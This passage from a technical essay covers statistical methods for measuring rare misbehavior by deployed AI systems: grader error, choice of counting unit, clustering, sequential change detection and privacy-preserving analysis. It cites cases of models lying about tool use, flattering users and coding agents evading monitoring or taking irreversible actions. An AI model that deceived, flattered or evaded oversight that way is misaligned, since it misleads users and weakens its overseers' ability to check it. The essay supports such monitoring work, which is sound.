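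Comparing a grader with human labels cannot settle the dispute, because every human error counts against the grader. Suppose a perfect grader read the million conversations, and a reviewer with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate supplied the reference labels. The reviewer would label 1,090 conversations as misbehavior. The grader would flag only 90 of those, so its sensitivity would appear to be 8%.

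A fair test of human labels and the grader needs cases where the truth is known from another source. If an AI claims to have searched the web, the tool log shows whether it did. If it claims that code passed its tests, someone can check the test results. People and the grader would label the same transcripts separately, with the same context but without the logs or results that settle each case. About 200 bad transcripts would usually be enough to distinguish 90% sensitivity from 80%. The test should also include ordinary traffic, with every positive verdict checked against the logs. It should count how often people and the grader make the same mistake.

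Current evidence suggests that strong model graders can probably match crowdworkers at applying a clear rubric to clear cases, but it doesn't establish that they beat careful experts on rare behavior in real traffic. Labelers also can't tell from a log whether a model intended to deceive. Developers first have to agree on what observable evidence would count as intent. Until they do, even a more accurate labeler, human or model, will produce a rate that depends on the definition used.

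## Counting by turn, conversation, session or user

Even when reviewers agree on which replies are bad, the rate depends on what the developer counts. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. A conversation is a series of turns in one chat, and a session is one run of an agent on a task. Suppose the million conversations in the running example have ten turns each and come from 200,000 users, and 100 of the ten million replies are bad. The rate per turn is 1 in 100,000, but the other rates depend on where the bad turns fall:

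| Where the 100 bad turns fall | Conversations affected | Users affected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 conversations, all with different users | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100 conversations, 80 of them with four heavy users | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 20 conversations with five bad turns each, all with different users | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 20 conversations with five bad turns each, 16 of them with two heavy users | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 33,000 |

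An exact formula connects the units:

$$\text{conversation rate} = \text{turn rate}\times\frac{\text{average turns per conversation}}{\text{average bad turns per bad conversation}}$$

In the third row, that is 1 in 100,000 times ten, divided by five. The same formula works for users. The developer can look up the average length, but someone has to read bad conversations from start to finish to learn how many bad turns they contain.

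### Published rates in two units

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates by weekly user and by message for three kinds of distress:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

These figures describe the state users were in, not misbehavior by the model, but they show how much a rate can depend on the unit counted. By the formula, a ratio of 7 means that the average number of messages per user was seven times the average number of messages with these signs per affected user. Because the published figures are rounded, the actual ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 15. The ratio for suicide is probably too low, because the message figure includes implicit signs and the user figure includes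 only explicit ones.

A rate per user also needs a time period. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the yearly rate could range from 0.07%, with the same people every week, to 3.6%, with different people every week.

The choice of unit can shrink or widen the measured gap between two products. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents in a code editor or from the command line. They counted an episode of misalignment when a developer's pushback showed that something had gone wrong. Editor sessions had 2.6 times as many episodes per turn as command-line sessions (0.132 versus 0.051). But command-line sessions are longer, so the gap per session is smaller. The paper's breakdown of episodes by type implies about 0.85 episodes per editor session and 0.68 per command-line session,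 a difference of 25%.

The opposite happens in *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of conversations that users had shared publicly. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of ChatGPT's replies as toxic and 1.8% of Perplexity's, so ChatGPT's rate per reply was 1.6 times as high. Conversations averaged 5.28 turns on ChatGPT and 1.41 on Perplexity, which works out to about 15 flagged replies per 100 ChatGPT conversations and 2.5 per 100 Perplexity conversations, a sixfold difference.

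### Choosing a unit

Turns are the best unit for comparing models, as Williams and colleagues do with deployment simulation. The grader has only one reply to judge, and the rate doesn't rise just because users chat for longer. However, harmless turns dilute the rate. A model that added one turn to ask a clarifying question for every ten existing turns would lower its rate by about 9% without misbehaving any less. Grading single turns can also miss deception that builds up over several replies.

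Conversations are closer than turns to what users experience. If someone gets a false answer and then four replies defending it, a conversation rate counts that as one bad conversation. But users decide where a conversation ends, and some keep the same chat open for a month while others start a new one for every question.

For agents, a session is often the natural unit, because deleting a database is serious however many harmless actions the agent also took. Transluce reports its rates for coding agents per session, perhaps for this reason. Zhang points out that many of those sessions had no monitoring or review for the agent to evade. If only a quarter had any, evasion in 1.9% of all sessions would mean evasion in 7.6% of the sessions where it was possible. The 1.9% rate is more useful for predicting the number of incidents, and the 7.6% rate for judging how the agent behaves when it can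 evade oversight.

Users are the right unit for measuring exposure, the number of people a harm reached. A user who was lied to 50 times counts the same as one who was lied to once, so a developer should also report how many cases the worst-affected users had.

Turns are a poor unit for agents because they vary widely in length. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, while in early January one in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes. For agents that customers built on its models, Anthropic counted individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending an email, because it could not reliably link separate requests into sessions.

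Rates per token or per hour are possible too, but both depend on the model's habits. A wordy model looks better per token. A fast one looks worse per hour:

| | Slow agent | Fast agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bad tool calls | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Tool calls per hour | 100 | 400 |
| Bad calls per 100 hours | 1 | 2 |
| Bad calls per 100 tasks of 200 calls | 2 | 1 |

The fast agent is safer for anyone who wants a fixed amount of work done. The hourly rate matters mostly to the people who respond to incidents, since they can use it to estimate how many to expect on a shift.

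### Why multiplying by length can mislead

People often convert a turn rate $p$ into a conversation rate by assuming that every turn carries the same risk, whatever happened in the others. The chance of at least one bad turn in $L$ turns is then

$$1-(1-p)^L \approx Lp$$

If every conversation has ten turns and 1 in 100,000 turns is bad, then between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations contain at least one bad turn. The rate is highest when no conversation has more than one bad turn, and lowest when every turn in a bad conversation is bad.

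The range is much wider for long agent sessions. Anthropic classified 0.8% of tool calls as apparently irreversible, and Tang and colleagues cite a set of 6,000 coding sessions with about 59 tool calls each. If both figures applied to the same sessions, and every session had the same number of calls, the share with at least one irreversible action could be from 0.8% to 47%. It would be 38% if irreversible actions occurred independently of one another.

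Assuming that turns are independent also gives bad predictions about longer conversations. Suppose one conversation in 50,000 touches on a subject that makes the model lie in half of its replies, and the model never lies otherwise. The turn rate is again 1 in 100,000. If turns were independent, lengthening conversations from 10 turns to 20 would double the conversation rate. Here the rate barely rises, because nearly every conversation on that subject already contains a lie by the tenth turn.

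The evidence suggests that failures are not independent. In *ShareChat*, users who wrote more toxic messages got more toxic replies on all five platforms. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for behavior such as flattery and posing as human. Grok-4.7 failed 13.8% of its 3,147 checks and failed at least one check on 32.2% of the 969 user messages. If failures were independent, up to 38% of messages could have had at least one. The gap is modest, but it comes from different checks on the same reply. Repeats of the same behavior over several turns may well cluster more.

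Risk can also change as a conversation goes on. *FIGS* (2026) tests sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, over five user turns. Depending on the model, 91% to 96% of failures came after the first reply, compared with the 80% expected if every turn were equally risky. Some of that difference may arise because the judge quoted the clearest failure in each conversation, which was not necessarily the earliest. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions.

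Researchers have debated the same assumption for agents that fail at tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, for example from 90% to 81%. He has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Zhao proves that the usual data can't show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with constant risk, can produce the same curve. Zhao also cites an analysis of repeated attempts at the same tasks. In 83% of the sets, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. Much of the risk therefore seems to depend on which task the agent attempts.

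*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found that the risk of error rose during synthetic tasks. Accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last, and agents rarely recovered after an error. These studies are about mistakes, and misbehavior may follow a different pattern, but they give no reason to assume independence by default.

### False positives accumulate over turns

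A developer who runs a grader on every turn, and flags the conversation if any turn is flagged, has to allow for many chances of a false alarm. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent turns, independently, its false-positive rate for ten-turn conversations is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{10} = 1.0\%$$

This is the weak grader's rate in the running example. It would be 9.5% over 100 turns and 63% over 1,000 tool calls. A product with longer conversations therefore looks worse even if the model behaves just as well.

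False flags may cluster too. If they came in runs of five because the model kept repeating a phrase that the grader wrongly flagged, only about 0.2% of innocent ten-turn conversations would contain a false flag. Sensitivity can also rise with conversation length. If its misses were independent, a grader that catches half of all bad turns would catch 97% of conversations with five bad turns. Measuring both error rates on whole conversations is safer than calculating them from turn-level rates.

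Long rubrics cause the same problem. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia et al., 2026) describes a system for auditing AI models against a written specification, in which a transcript fails if it fails any applicable criterion. With $k$ criteria and a false-positive rate of $\alpha$ on each, the transcript's false-positive rate is $1-(1-\alpha)^k$, again assuming independent errors. The deception rubric has ten criteria, so a 1% false-positive rate on each would make 9.6% of innocent transcripts fail. Splitting one criterion into several can therefore raise the measured rate of misbehavior even if the model hasn't changed.

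### Clustering and the design effect

A simple random sample of conversations needs no adjustment for clustering if the developer only wants the rate in the traffic it was drawn from. Clustering matters when turns are sampled in groups, for instance when reviewers label all ten turns of every conversation they open. It also matters when the developer wants to apply the rate to other users or another month.

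Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error for grouped data. With labels $y_{ic}$ for unit $i$ in group $c$, $n$ units in total and an average label of $\bar y$, it is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}(y_{ic}-\bar y)(y_{jc}-\bar y)$$

The added term is positive when units in the same group tend to have the same label. If every group has $m$ units and the correlation within groups is $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$, which survey statisticians call the design effect. For a rare behavior there is a simpler approximation. If group $c$ contains $k_c$ bad units,

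$$\text{design effect}\approx\frac{\sum_c k_c^2}{\sum_c k_c}$$

If bad turns come in runs of five, the design effect is 5, so labeling all 2,000 turns in 200 conversations provides about as much information as labeling 400 turns from 400 different conversations. If reviewers find no bad turns, the rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.75% on the turn rate, rather than the 0.15% that 2,000 independent turns would give. An audit with no positives provides no evidence of how long the runs are, so it is safer to use the number of conversations. Zero bad conversations in 200 gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the conversation rate. This limit also applies to the turn rate when all conversations are the same length, because the turn rate then can't exceed the conversation rate.

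Heavy users can have an even larger effect. If 100 bad conversations come from four users with 20 each and 20 users with one each, the design effect is 16. The count of 100 then has a standard error of about 40, instead of 10, when used to predict the count for a different set of users.

Real data contain clusters like this. Tang and colleagues found misalignment in 52% of sessions that immediately followed a session with misalignment in the same code repository, compared with 34% of those that followed a session without any. Zhang reports that one user accounted for almost half of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion in SWE-chat. If 47 came from that user and the rest from 48 different people, the 95 cases would contain about as much information as four independent cases.

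Clustering affects ordinary benchmarks as well. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and found that the clustered standard errors were 3.05 times as large as the usual ones. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for such analyses and states that most evaluations are still published without error bars.

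A bootstrap by user is often easier than the formula. The analyst resamples whole users instead of single conversations, so each user's conversations are included or left out together. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy, applies the same method to its 388 test items, with 2,000 resamples. If the heaviest user in SWE-chat contributed 300 of the 4,990 sessions, resampling by user would give an interval of roughly 0.8% to 3.5% for monitor evasion, instead of 1.5% to 2.3%.

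The bootstrap still fails when there are no cases. It is also unreliable when a few users account for most of the cases, so the developer should then also publish the rate without those users. Having many messages doesn't help if they come from very few people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzes about 391,000 messages from 19 people. Even if the 19 were a random sample of users, a behavior that appeared in none of those messages could affect up to 15% of users.

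Test transcripts can be clustered too. Fogliato and colleagues audited GPT-5.5 for deception with 120 simulated conversations, five for each of 24 combinations of behavior and situation. They judged 82% compliant, which gives a 90% Wilson interval of about 75% to 87%. They warn that such intervals assume independent transcripts and may be too narrow when many test cases share a template. With a correlation of 0.25 within each combination, the design effect would be 2 and the interval 72% to 89%. Neither interval accounts for the judge's errors, and when Grok-4.3 judged the same transcripts, it rated 95% compliant. Both intervals also apply only to conversations generated this way, so adding transcripts would not make the result an estimate of the deployment rate.

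### When long conversations are likelier to enter the sample

Sampling turns uniformly is correct for estimating a rate per turn, but it makes a conversation with 55 turns eleven times as likely to be selected as one with five. Treating the result as a sample of conversations can therefore cause a large error. Anthropic notes that its sample of tool calls similarly overrepresents deployments that make many calls in a row.

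Suppose 900,000 conversations have five turns and 100,000 have 55, so the average is still ten, and each group contains 50 bad conversations. The true rate is 1 in 10,000. An analyst who draws random turns and reads the whole conversation around each will get a long conversation 55% of the time. The expected share of bad ones is

$$0.45\times\frac{50}{900{,}000}+0.55\times\frac{50}{100{,}000}=0.03\%$$

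This is three times too high. Weighting each conversation by one over its number of turns corrects it, just as inverse-probability weights correct a grader-guided sample. If reviewers saw only the sampled turn, weighting can't help, because they wouldn't know whether the rest of the conversation was bad.

### What to state with a rate

Fogliato and colleagues list four things that readers need in order to interpret a measurement: the concept, the unit, the population and the quantity being estimated. For a misbehavior rate, a developer should state:

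- the definition of the behavior, and whether the denominator includes units in which it could not have occurred
- the unit and where it begins and ends, with a time period for any rate per user
- the traffic covered and the traffic left out
- how units entered the sample, and any weights
- how much of each unit the grader or reviewer read, and how labels on turns or criteria became a label on the whole
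- the grader's error rates for the same unit as the published rate
- the number of conversations and users behind the estimate, and the level at which the interval allows for clustering

It also helps to publish estimates of the number of bad turns, bad conversations and affected users, along with the total number of each, so that readers can work out the rate in the unit they need. For the third row of the first table, the developer would report 100 bad turns out of ten million, in 20 of one million conversations, affecting 20 of 200,000 users.

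## Detecting a change in the rate after a model update

The rates measured before and after a model update will almost never be equal. The developer has to decide whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, and whether the new model caused it.

### How many turns a comparison needs

Suppose the old model lies in 10 of every 100,000 turns, and the developer wants to know if the new one lies in 15. A standard plan accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and asks for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. With an old rate of $p_0$ and a new rate of $p_1$, each model needs

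$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2} \approx \frac{7.84\times 0.00025}{0.00005^2} = 784{,}000$$

turns. About 78 of the old model's turns and 118 of the new one's would then be bad. Smaller changes take far more data:

| New rate per 100,000 (old rate: 10) | Turns per model |
|---|---|
| 11 | 16.5 million |
| 15 | 784,000 |
| 20 | 235,000 |
| 30 | 78,000 |

If the developer already knows the old rate almost exactly, about 360,000 turns from the new model are enough to detect the rise to 15.

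These figures assume that every label is correct. False positives shrink the apparent rise and add noise, so with the running example's grader, a comparison of raw flags would take about 79 million turns per model. One stratified human audit of each model, with Neyman allocation, would be too imprecise to detect the rise reliably, because the difference between the two estimates would have a standard error of about 145 cases per million, nearly three times the rise of 50.

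### Why daily checks raise false alarms

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If a dashboard tests each day's new data at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is $1-0.95^{30}$, or 79%. With 20 behaviors on the dashboard, the developer should expect about 30 false alarms a month.

Testing all the data so far is better, because each day's test reuses the earlier data, but the chance of a false alarm still grows with each look. It is about 19% after 10 equally spaced looks, 25% after 20 and 32% after 50, and it approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

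Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms, using simulated streams of graded responses in which nothing had changed. A common test that compared recent scores with a baseline after every observation, at the 5% level, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams from one dataset and 67% from another. The developer could divide the 5% by the number of planned tests, but would have to fix that number in advance, and real changes would be harder to detect.

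### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 that lets the analyst stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It compares how well the two rates explain the data. After $n$ turns with $x$ bad ones, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-x}$$

For rates of 10 and 15 per 100,000, each bad turn multiplies the ratio by 1.5, and every 10,000 innocent turns reduce it by 39%. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, the developer concludes that the rate has risen if the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16, and that it has not if the ratio falls to 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. Otherwise, the test continues.

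Wald's test takes about 140,000 turns on average if the rate is still 10, and about 190,000 if it is 15. A fixed-size test for a rise, with the same error rates and a known old rate, needs about 290,000. Wald's test suits a release because the developer knows when the change would have happened, but it is less suitable for a rate that could rise at any time.

### A CUSUM on weekly counts

In 1954, E. S. Page adapted Wald's idea to detect changes that occur at unknown times. His cumulative sum (CUSUM) method adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero. Months with little misbehavior therefore can't build up a negative total that hides a later rise in the rate.

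Suppose the developer checks 100,000 turns a week and counts the confirmed cases, $x_t$. A week's evidence for a rate of 15 over a rate of 10 is $0.405x_t-5$. Dividing by 0.405 gives $x_t - 12.3$, and rounding 12.3 to 12 makes the chart easy to run by hand:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - 12)$$

The developer raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches 10. In this artificial series, the true rate rises from 10 to 15 after week 6:

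| Week | Cases | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 5 | 14 | 2 |
| 6 | 7 | 0 |
| 7 | 14 | 2 |
| 8 | 17 | 7 |
| 9 | 12 | 7 |
| 10 | 18 | 13 (alarm) |

The alarm comes four weeks after the change, which is also the average delay if weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution. The next table compares the CUSUM with a Shewhart chart, which here raises an alarm whenever a single week has 19 or more cases.

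| | CUSUM | Single-week rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms | 162 weeks | 139 weeks |
| Average delay if the rate rises to 15 | 4.0 weeks | 5.5 weeks |
| Average delay if the rate rises to 20 | 1.8 weeks | 1.6 weeks |

The CUSUM is better at detecting moderate, lasting rises because it combines evidence from several weeks. The single-week rule detects a doubling of the rate slightly faster.

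Even with an average of 162 weeks between false alarms, the chance of one in any year is about 27%. With 20 independent behaviors on separate charts, a false alarm would occur about every eight weeks. Raising the threshold from 10 to 15 would increase the time between false alarms across the 20 charts to nearly a year, but detecting a rise to 15 would then take longer, between five and six weeks on average. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (Baron and Malov, 2025) derives thresholds that limit the chance of any false alarm over a fixed period.

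*KAISEN* (2026), which audits medical risk models for fairness, shows the same trade-off in simulations. Doubling its CUSUM threshold reduced the runs with a false alarm from 11 to 3 out of 48. However, the median delay rose from zero to two monitoring windows, and the chart detected the change in 38 runs instead of 41.

Small changes take much longer to detect than large ones. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses a CUSUM to detect when a company serving a language model starts giving worse answers, and notes that the delay is inversely proportional to the square of the change. A rise from 10 to 12.5 would therefore take roughly four times as long to detect as a rise from 10 to 15.

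### Gaps between very rare cases

If a behavior occurs once in a million turns, a weekly count from 100,000 turns will be zero about 90% of the time. The developer can instead record how many turns pass between cases. At a constant rate $p$, the gaps average $1/p$ turns, and the chance of a gap shorter than $g$ is about $1-e^{-pg}$.

A single short gap is weak evidence. At one in a million, 5% of gaps are shorter than about 51,000 turns, and if the rate doubled, only 10% would be. A CUSUM can combine the gaps. To look for a doubling, the developer adds

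$$\ln 2 - p_0 g$$

after each case, so any gap shorter than 69% of the old average raises the total. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) applies a related method to escalator faults and repairs. It had enough evidence for an alarm by the 16th observation, while a Shewhart chart missed the change even with a much more lenient threshold.

A chart of the gaps between cases can be updated as soon as each case arrives, but cases are still slow to accumulate. If the rate doubled from one to two per million turns, ten cases would take about a year to arrive at 100,000 turns a week.

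### E-values and confidence sequences

A CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing ever changes. Tests based on e-values can keep the chance of ever giving one to at most 5%. An e-value is a measure of evidence that can't be negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. A running e-value, called an e-process, works like the gambler's wealth in betting intervals. By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the developer checks it.

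Wald's likelihood ratio is an e-process if the old rate is known. The developer could drop the lower stopping limit, check the ratio every day, and raise an alarm only when it reaches 20. If the new model's rate were 15 from the start, the alarm would come after about 290,000 turns on average.

The guarantee makes detection slower when the change comes late. After 20 weeks without a change, at 100,000 turns a week, the ratio would typically have shrunk so much that a rise to 15 would take another 20 weeks to detect. The developer should therefore start a new e-process at each release. A monitor designed for a single model may also lose its guarantee when the model changes. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) describes a protocol that preserves the guarantee across repeated changes to a question-answering system if the operator meets three conditions that others can check.

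In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) used betting to detect changes in toxicity. They gave the same prompts to an original model and a changed one, and trained a small neural network to bet on differences between the two sets of toxicity scores. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected nearly 80% of even the mildest changes, which came from fine-tuning that removed a model's safety training, and false alarms stayed below 5%. They also added a tolerance setting so the test can ignore differences too small to matter. These results are encouraging for changes that affect many replies, but a sample of 2,000 would usually contain no examples of a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 turns.

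The rate may have changed even if an e-process raises no alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which is about checking individual outputs as a model writes them, notes that such tests limit false alarms but don't guarantee catching a real problem.

A confidence sequence applies the same idea to an estimate. It gives an interval $C_t$ after each observation, with

$$\Pr(\text{the true rate is in } C_t \text{ at every } t) \ge 95\%$$

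A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after each new sample, with at least a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval has this guarantee only for a single sample size fixed in advance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses confidence sequences to stop a benchmark once the estimate is precise enough. To compare the models before and after an update, the developer could compute a 97.5% confidence sequence for each and report a change if the intervals ever stop overlapping. If the rate has not changed, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

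The ATLAS method of Lin and colleagues combines confidence sequences with stratified human labels. One of their tests used a set of 30,908 image labels, 8.1% of them wrong. ATLAS estimated the error rate to within two percentage points after a median of 1,394 reviews with guided sampling, or 1,539 with random sampling. An ordinary Wald interval would need 748, though that figure assumes the analyst already knows the true variance. Being able to stop at any time therefore roughly doubled the number of reviews, and guided sampling reduced it by only about 9%.

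They also tried a Bayesian interval that takes less computation, for a measure of wildlife diversity. It contained the true value when the audit stopped in 96 of 100 audits, but it contained the true value at every check in only 71. Someone watching the interval throughout would have seen it exclude the true value at least once in 29 audits, far more often than its 95.5% level suggests.

ATLAS is good evidence that confidence sequences can be practical for common errors, but it audited fixed datasets, so it didn't have to detect a change. On news text in which 1.2% of labels were wrong, it needed only 281 reviews because the margin of two percentage points was wider than the error rate.

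### What else changes along with the model

A valid test can show that the measured rate changed, but not that the new model caused the change, because traffic also changes. For example, students return in September, and a news event can bring in many political questions.

Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly misbehavior rates varied within each deployment of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with how much they changed from one model to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments, but above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were larger. The researchers left out GPT-5.4 because its data covered too little of its deployment.

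Chance probably explains some of the weekly variation. The GPT-5 sample had about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, so a behavior with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would have appeared in only one or two conversations a week. Williams and colleagues also warn that updates to system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, confound the comparison.

Even so, an alarm threshold based only on sampling error is too low. Suppose shifts in traffic make the true rate vary from month to month with a standard deviation of 30% of its average. If the average is 10 per 100,000, the difference between two months has a standard deviation of 4.2 per 100,000, however many turns the developer grades. A rise of 5 would be unremarkable, and a rise would have to reach about 8 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Developers should therefore measure normal variation during periods without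 updates and include it in the threshold. A fivefold jump is much harder to attribute to traffic than a typical difference between two releases.

Models can also change without an announcement, for example through fine-tuning, a new system prompt or compression to lower numerical precision (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive, although it could not confirm individual changes with the providers. A grader that runs on such a service may change too.

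A newer grader isn't predictably stricter or more lenient than the old one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient, Gemma's change was too small to be sure of, and the new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. They recommend about 200 test calls before switching. If only the average score has changed, the developer can recalibrate, but if the ranking of the items has changed, the developer needs to rescore the old items. A grader that no longer separates good items from bad should not be used.

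The calibration can fail even if the grader stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that a grader's agreement with people can decline because the cases have changed, which makes reusing old error rates risky. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends that developers suspend the old calibration when an alarm suggests a new regime, and rebuild it on current data.

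### Randomized rollouts, regrading and weekly audits

The best protection against shifts in traffic is to run both models at once. The developer randomly assigns users to the old or new model, keeps the system prompt and grader the same, and compares the two misbehavior rates over the same weeks. A news event then affects both groups equally.

This also gives a simple sequential test. If the two models each handle half of the turns and have equal rates, a confirmed case is equally likely to come from either one. The developer starts with an e-value of 1, multiplies it by 1.2 when a case comes from the new model and by 0.8 when it comes from the old one, and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. If the true rates are 10 and 15 per 100,000, this takes about 150 cases, or roughly 600,000 turns per model. The developer doesn't need to know the old rate. Counting each user at most once prevents one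 heavy user from deciding the result. To estimate the size of the change as well, the developer could use Turner and Grünwald's confidence sequences for two rates, cited in the review of monitoring methods in *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026).

Randomization doesn't help if the grader makes different errors on the two models. People should therefore confirm the flags without knowing which model wrote each reply, and audit some unflagged replies from both models.

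When the grader itself changes, the developer can run the new version on old transcripts. If its false-positive rate has risen from 1% to 1.1%, it will flag about 11,090 of the running example's million conversations instead of 10,089. The conversations are the same, so the extra 1,000 flags must come from the change in the grader. People can then read a sample of the conversations on which the two versions disagree.

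Li automates a smaller version of this check. The current grader regularly rescores a fixed set of 200 human-labeled items, and an e-process tracks the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels. When Li replaced the grader with a slightly more lenient model, the e-process detected the change on 97% of streams from one dataset and 83% from the other. A method related to the CUSUM, with a comparable false-alarm limit, detected it on 8% and 40%. The scores were ordinary quality ratings, though, and 200 items are far too few to reveal a small rise in false positives. Old transcripts also can't reveal errors that the grader makes only on the new model's style of writing.

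Only fresh human labels can reveal those errors. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly audit at Netflix in which people rate about 300 machine-written explanations of why the service recommended a title. If the grader's agreement with people falls too far, the system revises the grader's rubric, and a person reviews the revision.

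In the running example, auditing 300 random conversations a week would find a bad one about once every 33 weeks. If people read 500 randomly chosen flags a week instead, they would confirm about 4.5 cases a week, or 6.7 if the rate of misbehavior rose by half. A CUSUM on those counts would take roughly two months to detect the rise. But if the new model misbehaved in a way that the grader didn't flag, the count would stay the same, so the developer should reserve part of each week's audits for unflagged conversations. The developer should also keep the selection rule fixed, because changing it could change the count even if the model's behavior stayed the same.

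## What privacy protection costs the estimate

To audit unflagged conversations, auditors must be allowed to read them. Many contain medical, legal or business details, so developers restrict who can see the text and often publish only totals and summaries. These restrictions can remove small counts from a report or add noise to them. They can also prevent anyone from checking what the grader missed, which usually matters more.

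### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system Anthropic built to study conversations with its Claude models without having people read them. It works as follows:

1. A language model summarizes each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out names and other identifying details. It can also assign labels, such as a safety concern score from 1 to 5.
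2. A second model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then groups them into clusters.
3. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.

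In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated checker found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of Clio's summaries and none of its cluster descriptions. In another test, Clio sorted about 19,500 synthetic conversations by topic with 94% accuracy. That test had only 20 broad topics, so it provides little evidence about behavior that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

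### When small clusters disappear

Suppose the 100 bad conversations in the running example all contain lies about web searches. Clio groups conversations by subject, so these might form 20 clusters of five, one about flight prices, another about drug doses and so on. If the system discards clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, the report will omit all 100. The lies might instead end up in larger clusters, such as one of 300 conversations about travel. That cluster would stay in the report, but its description would probably be about travel rather than lying. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviors.

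A minimum cluster size also distorts comparisons over time. If a cluster of lies grew from 45 conversations to 55, the reported number would jump from zero to 55.

A developer who already knows which behavior to count can avoid this problem by having a grader label every conversation and publishing the total. *Who's in Charge?* did this to measure how often Claude conversations risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions, and used clusters only to describe the patterns. For its own safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorized staff can trace the results to accounts.

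### Adding noise to a total

Clio's safeguards depend on language models following instructions, and Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, found that such layered protections can leak private information. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one record. A method $M$ is differentially private if, for any set of results $S$,

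$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, one person's record can make any published result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

The simplest way to protect a total is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2/\varepsilon$ if each user counts at most once. At $\varepsilon = 1$, that is 1.4, so a true total of 100 would usually appear as a number between 97 and 103. The stratified audit already has a standard error of 91, so this noise makes no practical difference. Other choices cost more:

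| What the developer protects in the running example | Standard error from the noise |
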